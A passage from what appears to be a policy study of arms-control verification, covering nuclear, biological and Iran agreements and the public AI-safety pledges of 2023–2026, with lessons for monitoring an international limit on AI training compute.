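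Tactical nuclear weapons are relatively short-range and include artillery shells, mines and depth charges. In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow raised fears about who controlled the Soviet ones. On 27 September Bush announced on live television that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched tactical weapons and remove the others from its surface ships and attack submarines. He would do this regardless of what the Soviet Union did, but he invited it to take similar steps.

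Gorbachev replied on television on 5 October that the Soviet Union would eliminate its nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships, destroying some and storing the rest. Bush and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, made more pledges in January 1992. Together, the pledges became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. They were not legally binding, included no inspections, and did not require either government to tell the other how many warheads it had.

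The cuts were nevertheless large and fast. By May 1992 all Soviet tactical weapons outside Russia had been moved there, and by July the United States had finished withdrawing its own ground-launched and naval weapons from overseas bases and ships. It kept some air-delivered nuclear bombs in Europe. No previous nuclear treaty had covered these weapons, except for some of the missiles eliminated under the INF Treaty.

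The number of warheads left in Russia is much less certain. Outside estimates of the Soviet stockpile in 1991 range from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000 tactical warheads. Russian officials have said they cut it by three-quarters, which would have left about 3,000 to 5,500, depending on the starting figure. More recent American estimates are 1,000 to 2,000. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments. Russia's foreign ministry answered that the pledges had been gestures of goodwill, not obligations. No inspector could settle the dispute, and without an agreed text there was no shared definition of what Russia had committed to do.

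Both governments had reasons to make the cuts anyway. Bidgood and Revill report that the US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear missiles from its surface ships, and that Bush wanted to save money. Dick Cheney, his defence secretary, was less enthusiastic about losing weapons he thought reassured allies. In Moscow, many senior officials doubted the American offer was genuine. But an internal Soviet estimate put the savings from Gorbachev's measures at about 11 billion roubles, which mattered to a government in a deep economic crisis.

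A public pledge does not always get this kind of answer. In July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons, after giving Ronald Reagan one day's notice by letter. American officials dismissed this as propaganda. They also believed that the Soviets had carried out unusually many tests just before stopping, so they would lose little by the halt. Bush gave Gorbachev even less notice in 1991, telephoning him on the day of the broadcast, but by then the two leaders were on good terms and Bush was offering to destroy weapons. Bidgood and Revill can't say which of these differences mattered most, but the comparison suggests that a rival pays attention to how much the government making an announcement will give up.

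### From Singapore to Hanoi

On 12 June 2018 Trump and Kim Jong Un, the leader of North Korea, met in Singapore and signed a short joint statement. Kim committed his country to "work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula". The statement did not define denuclearisation, set a date or mention inspections. Trump said afterwards that there would be verification, and that the United States would suspend its military exercises with South Korea. The next day he wrote on Twitter that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat.

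The two governments had not agreed on what the promise meant. American officials took it to mean that North Korea would give up its weapons. In December 2018 North Korean state media said it also meant removing the American nuclear threat to the peninsula. North Korea kept producing material for bombs, as Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, told the Senate six weeks after the summit. This did not clearly break the joint statement, which only required North Korea to work towards a goal.

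The leaders met again in Hanoi in February 2019. North Korea offered to dismantle its main nuclear complex at Yongbyon in return for relief from most of the economic sanctions the UN had imposed since 2016. The Americans wanted the deal to cover other sites as well, including some that North Korea had not acknowledged, and Trump left without an agreement.

Trump walked away from the talks in Vietnam, even though he had presented the negotiations as a personal triumph and had travelled there with the world's press. If a public promise to make a deal pushes leaders to accept poor terms, the pressure should have been strong here. Democratic leaders in Congress, who opposed him on most things, said he had been right to refuse a bad deal. In the model's terms, the harm from failure (A) was smaller than the harm from a weak agreement. The vague wording may have helped, since Trump could say the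 process was continuing. The early announcement left the two countries with a promise that neither could check, but it did not lead them to accept weak inspections.

### Other reasons for weak checks

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that weak verification stems from how hard it is for outsiders to distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and from how closely the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. When the uses look alike, inspectors need more access, and when the technology is widely integrated, that access exposes more secrets. Agreements are hardest to reach when both conditions hold.

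This explanation fits biological weapons well. It also fits most of Mahley's speech, which he could have given even if Nixon had never announced anything. Tactical nuclear weapons posed a different difficulty. The warheads have no civilian use, but they are small, and the guns, ships and aircraft that carry them often carry conventional weapons too. Counting the warheads would have meant admitting foreigners to storage sites, which were among the most secret places either country had. The explanation is weaker for North Korea. International inspectors had worked at Yongbyon in earlier years and knew how to monitor a reactor, although finding hidden sites would have been much harder.

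George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom offer a different explanation in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They argue that governments often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than what the governments would have done anyway. Such an agreement needs little enforcement, so its good record is not evidence of how a more demanding agreement would fare without enforcement.

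The American side of the biological case fits the earlier model almost perfectly. Nixon gave up weapons that his advisers considered nearly useless, and he trusted nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The harm from undetected cheating (H) was therefore no greater than the gain from a deal (V), so the lowest acceptable level of monitoring was zero before accounting for publicity. The same was true of Bush, who was willing to make his cuts even if Moscow did nothing. The Soviet Union in 1972, however, wanted biological weapons enough to spend a fortune on them, so for that government the ban was demanding. The lack of checks suited both governments, because the Soviets intended to cheat and the Americans had little to lose if they did.

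A verified deal may also have been impossible in these cases. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union was still refusing intrusive inspections in other negotiations, and it would hardly have admitted foreigners to laboratories where it was breaking the treaty. In the autumn of 1991 there was no time to negotiate warhead inspections, and the Soviet Union ceased to exist that December. In Hanoi, North Korea had offered to let American experts watch it dismantle Yongbyon, so some verification was available, but not of the whole programme. The most likely missed opportunity is the biological protocol of the 1990s, because Russia had admitted the Soviet programme and governments had just agreed to inspect chemical plants. Littlewood's account suggests that wide disagreements remained even then.

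These explanations create a selection problem for anyone comparing agreements. Governments may announce first mainly in cases where verification was going to be difficult. Suppose that there are 100 possible agreements, half on subjects that are easy to inspect and half on subjects that are hard. Strong checks follow in 80% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones, and publicity has no effect at all. If governments announce first in most of the hard cases, the results might look like this:

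| Subject | Announced first | Of which strong checks | Verification settled first | Of which strong checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to inspect | 10 | 8 | 40 | 32 |
| Hard to inspect | 40 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 50 | 16 (32%) | 50 | 34 (68%) |

Agreements announced first were half as likely to get strong checks, but the totals alone are poor evidence that announcing first was the cause. The three cases in this section are even weaker evidence, because the checks stayed weak in all of them. They can show how the checks came to be weak, and factors other than announcing first explain most of that weakness.

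Publicity may still have done some damage in the biological case, because once Nixon had renounced the weapons unconditionally, his negotiators could no longer offer to give them up in exchange for inspections. A government that has already stopped its largest training runs could similarly have less to offer when it asks for access to a rival's data centres. But unlike a country that has destroyed its weapons, it can threaten to start again within days if it has kept its chips.

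### What the unverified promises achieved

The clearest gain came from the 1991 pledges. START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the two presidents had signed that July, had taken about nine years to negotiate. If Bush had insisted on similar checks for tactical weapons, thousands of warheads might still have been scattered across the Soviet republics when the country broke up. No agreement since has let inspectors count Russia's tactical warheads, so waiting for verification could have taken more than thirty years. Bidgood and Revill also credit the pledges with helping prepare the way for a second START treaty and joint work on securing nuclear material.

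The benefits of the biological ban are harder to measure. The United States did destroy its weapons. CBW Events' account of the ninth session says that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and gives the convention a major part of the credit. But the weapons' unreliability, which helped persuade Nixon to give them up, would also have discouraged others. To separate the treaty's effect from that of unreliability, we would need to know which governments considered a programme and dropped it because of the treaty, and governments seldom publish such decisions.

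Because the convention made the Soviet programme illegal, other governments had grounds to demand answers once they had evidence. After the first defector described the programme, Britain and the United States pressed Moscow about it in private, and in 1992 Yeltsin acknowledged the violation and ordered an end to the work. However, NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* describes considerable uncertainty about how much of the inherited capability Russia has dismantled.

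## Agreements whose monitoring was strengthened after the announcement

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a limit on underground nuclear tests that neither could check with confidence. They ratified it sixteen years later, with new rules that let each side's scientists place instruments next to the other's bombs. Agreements on missiles, civilian nuclear material and Iran's nuclear programme also gained better checks after governments made their aims public. The announcement seldom contributed much to these improvements, and their main causes differed from case to case.

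### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow. It banned underground nuclear tests with an explosive yield above 150 kilotons (150,000 tons of TNT). According to the Federation of American Scientists, a protocol confined tests to designated sites and listed technical data for the two governments to exchange.

Each government had to estimate the other's yields from distant seismic waves. The magnitude m of these waves rises with the logarithm of the yield Y, roughly as

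m = a + 0.75 log₁₀ Y,

where a depends on the rock. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, carried the waves better than the rock under the American site in Nevada, so an explosion of a given size registered a larger magnitude. If the difference was 0.3, an analyst who used the Nevada value of a would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal test of 100 kilotons would look like an illegal one of 250.

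Analysts could have corrected for the local rock if they had known the true yields of a few past Soviet tests. The protocol required the two countries to exchange such data, but only once both had ratified the treaty. American doubts about Soviet yields became a reason not to ratify, so the data that might have settled those doubts stayed secret.

Both countries kept to the 150-kiloton limit in the meantime. FAS records that each announced separately in 1976 that it would observe the limit pending ratification. President Carter then put the treaty aside to seek a complete test ban. The Reagan administration refused to ratify it without better verification, and in 1984 it accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. In 1986 the CIA revised its method and lowered its estimates of Soviet yields, which makes the accusation look weaker.

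Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, was much more willing than his predecessors to admit foreigners. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let American seismologists working with a private environmental group set up instruments near the Kazakh test site. That summer the US House of Representatives voted to stop paying for almost all tests above one kiloton. The House dropped the demand in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik, and in return Reagan promised to ask the Senate to approve the treaty, though he still wanted better checks first.

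His officials favoured measuring the explosion from close by. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads. They work out the shock wave's speed from how fast the cable shortens, then use that speed to calculate the yield. The method depends much less on distant geology, but one side has to bring the cable to the other's test site.

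In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tried out on-site measurement in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. Each side could compare the cable readings with its seismic estimates. Negotiators then wrote a new protocol, agreed in June 1990, that provided for close-in and seismic measurements of larger tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to none, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*.

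The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiments' success for ratification. The experiments certainly gave negotiators tested equipment and procedures to write into the protocol. But they were possible only because Gorbachev was willing to open a secret test site and Reagan needed something to show Congress. Brezhnev probably would not have accepted a similar offer.

The new checks came too late to be of much use, because the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test. For the previous sixteen years, the limit had depended on distant seismometers and the restraint of both governments, and as far as anyone can tell, both observed it.

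### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment of new American missiles in Western Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles. Journalists called this the zero option. Unlike the leaders in most of the cases so far, Reagan had no joint promise to keep, because the proposal came from one government. Many people expected Moscow to refuse, since it would be giving up missiles already in place in exchange for ones that had not arrived. The talks collapsed in 1983, when the first American missiles were delivered.

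Talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty resumed in 1985. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) says that Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the treaty's principles at Reykjavik in 1986. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that a missile deal wait for limits on American missile defences, which removed the largest remaining obstacle.

The United States then demanded inspections almost anywhere, which it could not accept itself. Soviet negotiators forced it to face this by agreeing to very intrusive inspections and expecting the same access to American bases and private factories. US intelligence agencies, defence contractors and the European countries that hosted the bases all had things they wanted to keep secret. In August 1987 the administration reduced its demands.

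Despite that retreat, the final monitoring regime was far stronger than anything the two countries had accepted before. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors checked each side's initial declarations, watched the missiles being destroyed and visited listed bases on short notice. They could make twenty short-notice visits a year for the first three years, fifteen a year for the next five and ten a year for the five after that, for a total of 185. Each side also stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories, where the sensor described earlier was in use.

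The American demand for inspections anywhere may have helped, because the Americans could retreat from it and still get extensive inspections. It could easily have failed with another Soviet leader. The complete ban also helped, because any missile found after the deadline was evidence of a violation. Under a limit of 100 missiles per side, an inspector who finds one must also know whether that side has more than 100.

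The Senate slightly improved the INF Treaty after Reagan and Gorbachev had signed it. In May 1988, Senate leaders postponed the ratification debate because American and Soviet officials disagreed about what inspectors could look at. Reagan and Gorbachev wanted the treaty in force by their upcoming Moscow summit, so the Senate could embarrass them by delaying, and it had only a few demands. The two countries' foreign ministers settled the disagreements within days.

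The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. The commission set up to resolve such disputes failed, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues conclude that governments should raise compliance concerns early and, where possible, privately, because they find that positions harden once a dispute is public. Publicity may therefore help negotiators win strong checks but do harm later, when officials use those checks to question each other's conduct.

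### Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

Governments chose to agree on the obligations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty before the details of the checks. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, committed countries without nuclear weapons never to acquire them and to accept inspections, called safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to Mayhew and colleagues, the agency's board began negotiating the contents of the standard safeguards agreement only after the treaty entered into force in 1970.

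Under the resulting system, a government declares its nuclear material and the agency's inspectors check the declaration using samples, measurements, seals and cameras. West Germany and Japan had large civilian nuclear industries and wanted to keep inspectors away from commercial secrets. Neither had yet ratified the treaty, and they used this as leverage to press for lighter routine checks. Delaying ratification can therefore help a party that wants weaker monitoring as well as one that wants stronger monitoring.

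The main weakness was that inspectors spent nearly all their time on what governments had declared. Iraq had a safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre. They checked the declared reactor fuel there while scientists in other buildings on the site worked on enriching uranium for a bomb. Inspectors discovered the programme only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

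Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, says that Iraq's near-success in building nuclear weapons drove governments to greatly strengthen the nuclear verification system. But exposing a violation doesn't always lead to better checks. The Biological Weapons Convention gained no inspectors after Russia admitted to a secret biological weapons programme.

One important difference is that the nuclear treaty already had an organisation to monitor it, the IAEA, which had inspectors, a budget and legal agreements with most of the countries concerned. Its board could improve the system without first persuading every party to the treaty. In 1992 the board confirmed that the agency could already request special inspections of places a government had not declared. In 1995 it endorsed further measures that needed no new legal authority, such as collecting environmental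 samples during ordinary inspections.

Governments needed a new legal text for the rest. The board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997, 27 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force. Governments that accept it declare more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mining, relevant research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can also visit other locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples there. The samples are especially useful because tiny particles of uranium can remain in a building long after the work has stopped.

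The protocol is voluntary, and a government planning to cheat has reason to stay out. About 140 countries have brought it into force. Iran signed it in 2003 and applied it for a time but never ratified it.

Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear monitoring systems followed weaker ones. He recommends building an incomplete system for AI early, with enough legal authority for officials to close its gaps quickly once there is political will. The contrast with biological weapons supports this advice. However, Baker started from the strongest nuclear systems and looked back, so the pattern doesn't show how often weak systems improve, and a government that accepts poor monitoring as a first step could still have it thirty years later.

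Strengthening monitoring slowly would also be riskier with AI. According to Baker, the Iraqi programme and others that inspectors had missed were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. This gave governments time to change the rules. An AI developer could finish a forbidden training run in a month and leave no physical evidence comparable to uranium dust.

### The Iran agreements of 2013 and 2015

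In November 2013 Iran reached an interim deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to limit its enrichment of uranium and to dilute or convert its most highly enriched stock. IAEA inspectors could visit its two enrichment plants daily. In return the six powers relaxed a few sanctions and released $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen oil revenue in instalments. Some instalments depended on the IAEA confirming that the dilution was on schedule.

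The Iran deal took effect in January 2014, only about eight weeks after it was announced. It counts as a staged agreement here because monitoring and limits began together and the larger obligations came later. Inspectors were already working in Iran and knew the sites, an advantage that negotiators would lack with AI.

On 2 April 2015, in Lausanne, the parties announced that they had agreed on the outline of a lasting deal. The American government published its own detailed list of terms the same day, and Iranian officials disputed it. The most visible disagreement was over how quickly sanctions would end. A week later Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that all sanctions had to end on the day of the agreement and that foreigners could not inspect military sites. Later in April Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, said that he expected access anywhere at any time.

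The framework had let both governments claim success before they agreed on what the inspectors could do. Each then promised its own public something the other could not accept. In the earlier model, Moniz's remark raised the political cost of weak checks (C) and Khamenei's speech raised the cost of intrusion (K), which together made a deal harder to reach.

Congress would not rely on either account. In May it passed a law, by 98 votes to one in the Senate, that required the president to submit the whole agreement, including its annexes, and an assessment of how well the United States could verify it. While Congress reviewed the text, he could not lift the sanctions it had imposed. The review gave Congress less power than the Senate has over a treaty, because Congress could reject the agreement only by passing a resolution that the president could veto. Opponents would then have needed two-thirds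 of both chambers to override him.

The parties finished the text on 14 July 2015. Inspectors would monitor Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, for 20 years and its supply of uranium ore for 25. Iran would apply the Additional Protocol provisionally. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, it and the agency would have 14 days to resolve the matter, a commission of the parties would have another 7 to decide, and Iran would have 3 more to comply.

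Critics often complained about the total of 24 days and quoted Moniz's remark against the administration. The delay was tolerable for uranium, because traces would probably survive a hurried clean-up, but it would be dangerous for AI. The cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier needs 29 days for a run of 10^26 operations, so a developer that had started five days before the request could finish before inspectors entered.

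Congress deserves only part of the credit for the monitoring. The American list published in April, before the law passed, already contained the long surveillance periods and the Additional Protocol. The law probably made vague wording less useful. Officials knew that hostile legislators would read each annex, so leaving a disagreement for later would have been politically risky.

The timing of the benefits seems to have mattered more. The main sanctions stayed in place until January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had removed most of its centrifuges and shipped out most of its enriched uranium. Iran had to admit inspectors to confirm these steps before it could get the money it wanted.

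The agreement did not last, despite its strong monitoring. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. In 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

### The memorandum of 2026

The United States and Iran had much less in place when they announced an agreement in 2026. They had been at war since the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Early on 15 June, the two governments and Pakistan, the mediator, said they had completed a memorandum on ending the war. Iran's official news agency published the text two and a half days later, according to China Daily's *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026).

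US and Iranian officials gave differing accounts of their memorandum even before the public could read it. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said that international inspectors would return to Iran, and described the memorandum as a very general document of about a page and a half, according to Guldogan (2026), in *Vance says nuclear inspectors to return to Iran under peace deal*. Rediff's *Do US, Iran differ on nuclear aspects of the MoU?* reports that Iranian officials said nuclear talks would come after the signing. Davenport (2026), in *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step*, observed that American officials had said little about what monitoring they wanted. She advised them to seek fixed deadlines for Iran to answer access requests, since no country was likely to accept inspections anywhere at any time.

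ECNS's *Read the full text of the 14-point MoU between U.S. and Iran* (2026) reproduces the text, which settled very little about verification. Iran repeated its promise not to develop nuclear weapons. The parties agreed that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, but they had yet to negotiate the method and schedule. They left the future of enrichment to a final deal, which they promised to reach within 60 days unless both agreed to more time. They also agreed to set up a mechanism to monitor compliance, but didn't say who would run it or what it could inspect. The text gave inspectors no right to enter a site on a particular date.

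In the meantime Iran was to maintain the "current status quo" of its nuclear programme. Nobody outside Iran could check this, because the IAEA had lost access to the enrichment sites after attacks on them in June 2025. The agency could not say how much material Iran held or where it was, so even if inspectors had arrived a month later, they would have had no starting inventory to compare with what they found.

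The disagreement about inspectors surfaced within days. On 18 June, IAEA head Rafael Grossi offered to work out the verification steps with both parties, according to Global Issues' *US-Iran deal* (2026). On 24 June he indicated that his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, while Tehran said they could come only after a final deal. ABC 10 News San Diego's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported both positions. Two days later Grossi still maintained that the deal granted access, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026).

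The order of the benefits also differed from 2013. Vance said that sanctions relief would follow once Iran acted on its uranium and allowed verification, according to The Tribune's *Trump, Vance sign MoU with Iran*, but this was true only of the permanent end of sanctions. Under the memorandum, the United States would begin lifting its naval blockade and allow Iranian oil exports as soon as the parties signed, and it would release frozen funds once they began carrying out the agreement. Talks on the nuclear terms would start only after these measures were under way. In return for these early measures, Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz to commercial ships but would not give access to its nuclear sites.

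In the earlier model, an inspected government with a gain (W) of 3, harm from intrusion (K) of 5 and nothing to lose by walking away would accept monitoring up to W/K, or 0.6. If it receives, and can keep, two of the three units of benefit before it admits inspectors, it has only one left to gain and will accept monitoring only up to 0.2.

The memorandum did not last long enough to test this. The two sides accused each other of violations and returned to fighting, and Trump said on 8 July that the agreement was "over", according to Ammon News' *US-Iran 60-day deadline for wider deal expires* (2026). When the 60 days ran out on 17 August, the parties had no final deal and disagreed about whether there was still a deadline to extend (Arab News' *Pakistan-brokered deadline for US-Iran peace deal expires with talks stalled*). They had set up working groups on nuclear issues and on monitoring.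 The immediate quarrel was over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, so it would be wrong to blame the collapse on the missing inspections.

On 18 November Grossi told the IAEA's board that, except for the Bushehr nuclear power station, Iran had given inspectors no information about its declared material and facilities, and no access to them, since the war of June 2025, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Iran now ties the inspectors' return to a wider political agreement, while Grossi wants to restore access through small technical steps without waiting for one. On 1 December Qatar was still trying to revive the US-Iran talks after months of deadlock, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

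### What forced the improvement

| Agreement | Aim or limit made public | Stronger checks agreed | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 1974 | 1990 | New Soviet leader, pressure from Congress, joint tests |
| INF Treaty | 1981, as an American proposal | 1987 | New Soviet leader, American insistence on inspections |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 1997 | Discovery of Iraq's programme, an existing inspectorate |
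| Iran agreements | 2013 | 2015 | Sanctions relief that depended on checks |
| US–Iran memorandum | 2026 | None by December 2026 | – |

The two American–Soviet cases are not really independent. Gorbachev's rise to power made both improvements possible, and the same officials worked on both. Counting them as two successes for American firmness would overstate its effect, since the Reagan administration had been firm for several years before 1985 with little result.

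Negotiators of an AI agreement can't arrange for a later leader to be as willing to accept on-site inspections as Gorbachev was. They can leave a later leader less to negotiate by keeping a technical working group in operation and including a right to review the monitoring at fixed intervals. They should also expect some successors to be hostile to the agreement. The change of American president in 2017 did more damage to the Iran nuclear agreement than any dispute over inspections had.

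A scandal is more likely than a helpful change of leader, but it is unreliable because somebody has to discover the violation, and for AI the discovery may come after the model exists. The contrast between nuclear and biological weapons suggests that governments would need an inspectorate already in place to use a scandal to strengthen monitoring. Even a small international body that only received declarations of large data centres would have staff who knew the sites and an agreed procedure for asking questions. After a scandal, its members could extend its powers faster than they could create a new body.

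Legislators could again press for stronger verification, though mainly in Washington. If a president submitted a compute limit as a treaty, a third of the Senate plus one could hold out for better checks. If the president made it an executive agreement, Congress would first have to pass a law like the one of 2015. China's legislature formally approves important treaties but is very unlikely to defy the leadership, so the pressure would come only from the American side. A veto also works only if the other government is willing to give way. The Senate got quick results in 1988 because the remaining disputes were small and Gorbachev wanted the treaty, whereas ratification of the test-ban treaty took sixteen years.

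Governments have more control over when they hand out benefits. The United States could release sales of advanced AI chips to China in instalments, each after inspectors had confirmed the previous shipment's location and checked a declared data centre. This would copy the most useful feature of the 2013 deal with Iran, which released frozen money in instalments. But chips have two weaknesses that frozen money did not. The buyer keeps them if the agreement fails, and the offer loses value as China learns to make better chips of its own.

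Iran's bargain was also one-sided, because nobody inspected American nuclear plants in return. In a compute agreement, Washington would have to admit inspectors too, and the most natural thing for each side to receive in return is the other's next restriction. Neither would have to lower its training threshold until inspections in the other country were working. A side that obstructed inspectors would therefore delay its rival's next restriction, which would be a loss if it wanted its rival restrained more than it wanted to go on training.

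Joint technical tests may be the easiest to copy. Two governments could each carry out a training run of known size while the other's experts tried to measure it with the instruments the negotiators were arguing about. Suppose a monitor knows that a data centre consumed 69 gigawatt-hours, and that each of the invented chips used earlier draws one kilowatt. The chips would have performed about 10^26 operations if they ran at 40% of full speed, but only half as many at 20%. A joint test would show how efficiently the other side's developers use their chips, much as the 1988 experiment helped each side interpret the other's seismic signals.

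Unlike the Soviet Union, which could not change the rock under its test site, a developer can run its software inefficiently on the day of the test and efficiently a week later. The monitor would then underestimate how many operations the developer can perform with a given amount of electricity. The experts would have to repeat the tests at short notice, or assume the highest efficiency that the hardware allows and accept some false alarms. Working out which is better would take time, but the governments could begin with existing equipment before they had agreed on any limit.

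## Public AI pledges and what followed them

Since 2023, AI companies and governments have made public promises about AI, usually before anyone had worked out how to check them. None of these promises caps compute, and most come from companies rather than states. But unlike the older arms-control cases, they involve the developers and the two governments that a compute limit would most need to bind.

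### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 President Biden announced that seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had accepted eight voluntary commitments. The companies promised, among other things, to let outside experts test their systems before release, to guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and to publish what their systems could and couldn't do. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The commitments came with no auditor, reporting schedule or penalty.

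In October 2023, about three months after announcing the commitments, Biden signed an executive order requiring developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of safety tests. Owners also had to report clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, the full speed of the 100,000 hypothetical chips in the earlier example. Developers could still exceed the training threshold, but the government had begun to monitor it. Biden's officials were already drafting the order when he announced the commitments, so the publicity probably did not cause it. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

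That left outsiders to judge the companies by what they published. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into a rubric and scored all sixteen companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on guarding model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them scored zero, which implies that the other five averaged about 54%.

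A company could guard its weights very well, keep quiet about it for good security reasons, and still score zero. A low score proves that a company broke its pledge only if it had promised to publish something. Anyone scoring a compute limit this way would have the same difficulty, because they could check whether a government had released a list of its data centres but not whether the list was complete.

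### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each company would define the thresholds at which it considered risks intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. It would not develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below those thresholds. This is closer to a training limit than anything in the 2023 commitments, but each company set its own thresholds and decided for itself whether it had crossed them.

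By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%, so the low scores partly reflect demanding criteria. The scores also measure the quality of the written plans, not whether companies follow them.

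In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google had made its model Gemini 2.5 Pro available that March but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. Google said it was meeting the commitments. It had called the early version experimental, so the dispute was partly about what counts as a release.

The firmest check came from a California law, signed in September 2025, that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and forbids them to make materially false statements about following it. Fines can reach $1 million. A company may still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the law can hold it only to its current commitments.

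### A promise to pause, and a promise to let evaluators in

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped one of its best-known promises. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version also introduced published safety roadmaps and risk reports, which offered outsiders more information about the company's work.

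The original pledge had committed Anthropic to holding back alone, the worst position in the prisoner's dilemma. Because the pledge was public, people noticed when the company withdrew it, but nobody could hold Anthropic to the original terms. A party to a compute limit could likewise announce a change of terms instead of cheating. Monitoring would not prevent this, but it could make it less likely if the party would otherwise leave for fear that others were racing ahead.

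In September 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. He also wanted coordination across the industry and between governments, but admitting the evaluators was the only step Anthropic committed to take without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same.

Evaluators inside a company could see unpublished work, which Wang and colleagues could not. How much this would reassure a competitor depends on whether the evaluators can choose what to examine and publish their findings without permission. If they report only to management, competitors learn nothing from them. Both promises were less than three months old at the beginning of December, too recent to have much of a record.

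### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers. A company should have internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team to make sure the controls work. An external auditor or evaluator should test the controls independently, and a committee of independent board members should oversee the reports and make sure managers fix any problems.

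Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding, and Mondaq notes that it sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge. It also doesn't name the auditors or detail what they should test. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving it legal force. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, says that the controls do not appear to apply to the wider AI industry.

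The accord's signatories announced the checking first and left the standard for later, the reverse of what most of this history would lead one to expect. They accepted no limit on compute or capability, so an auditor could find every control working at a company that was training as fast as it wanted.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates. Each company agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes another passage of the White House statement, in which the companies agreed to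 announce a "roadmap and timeline" for technical controls by the end of December.

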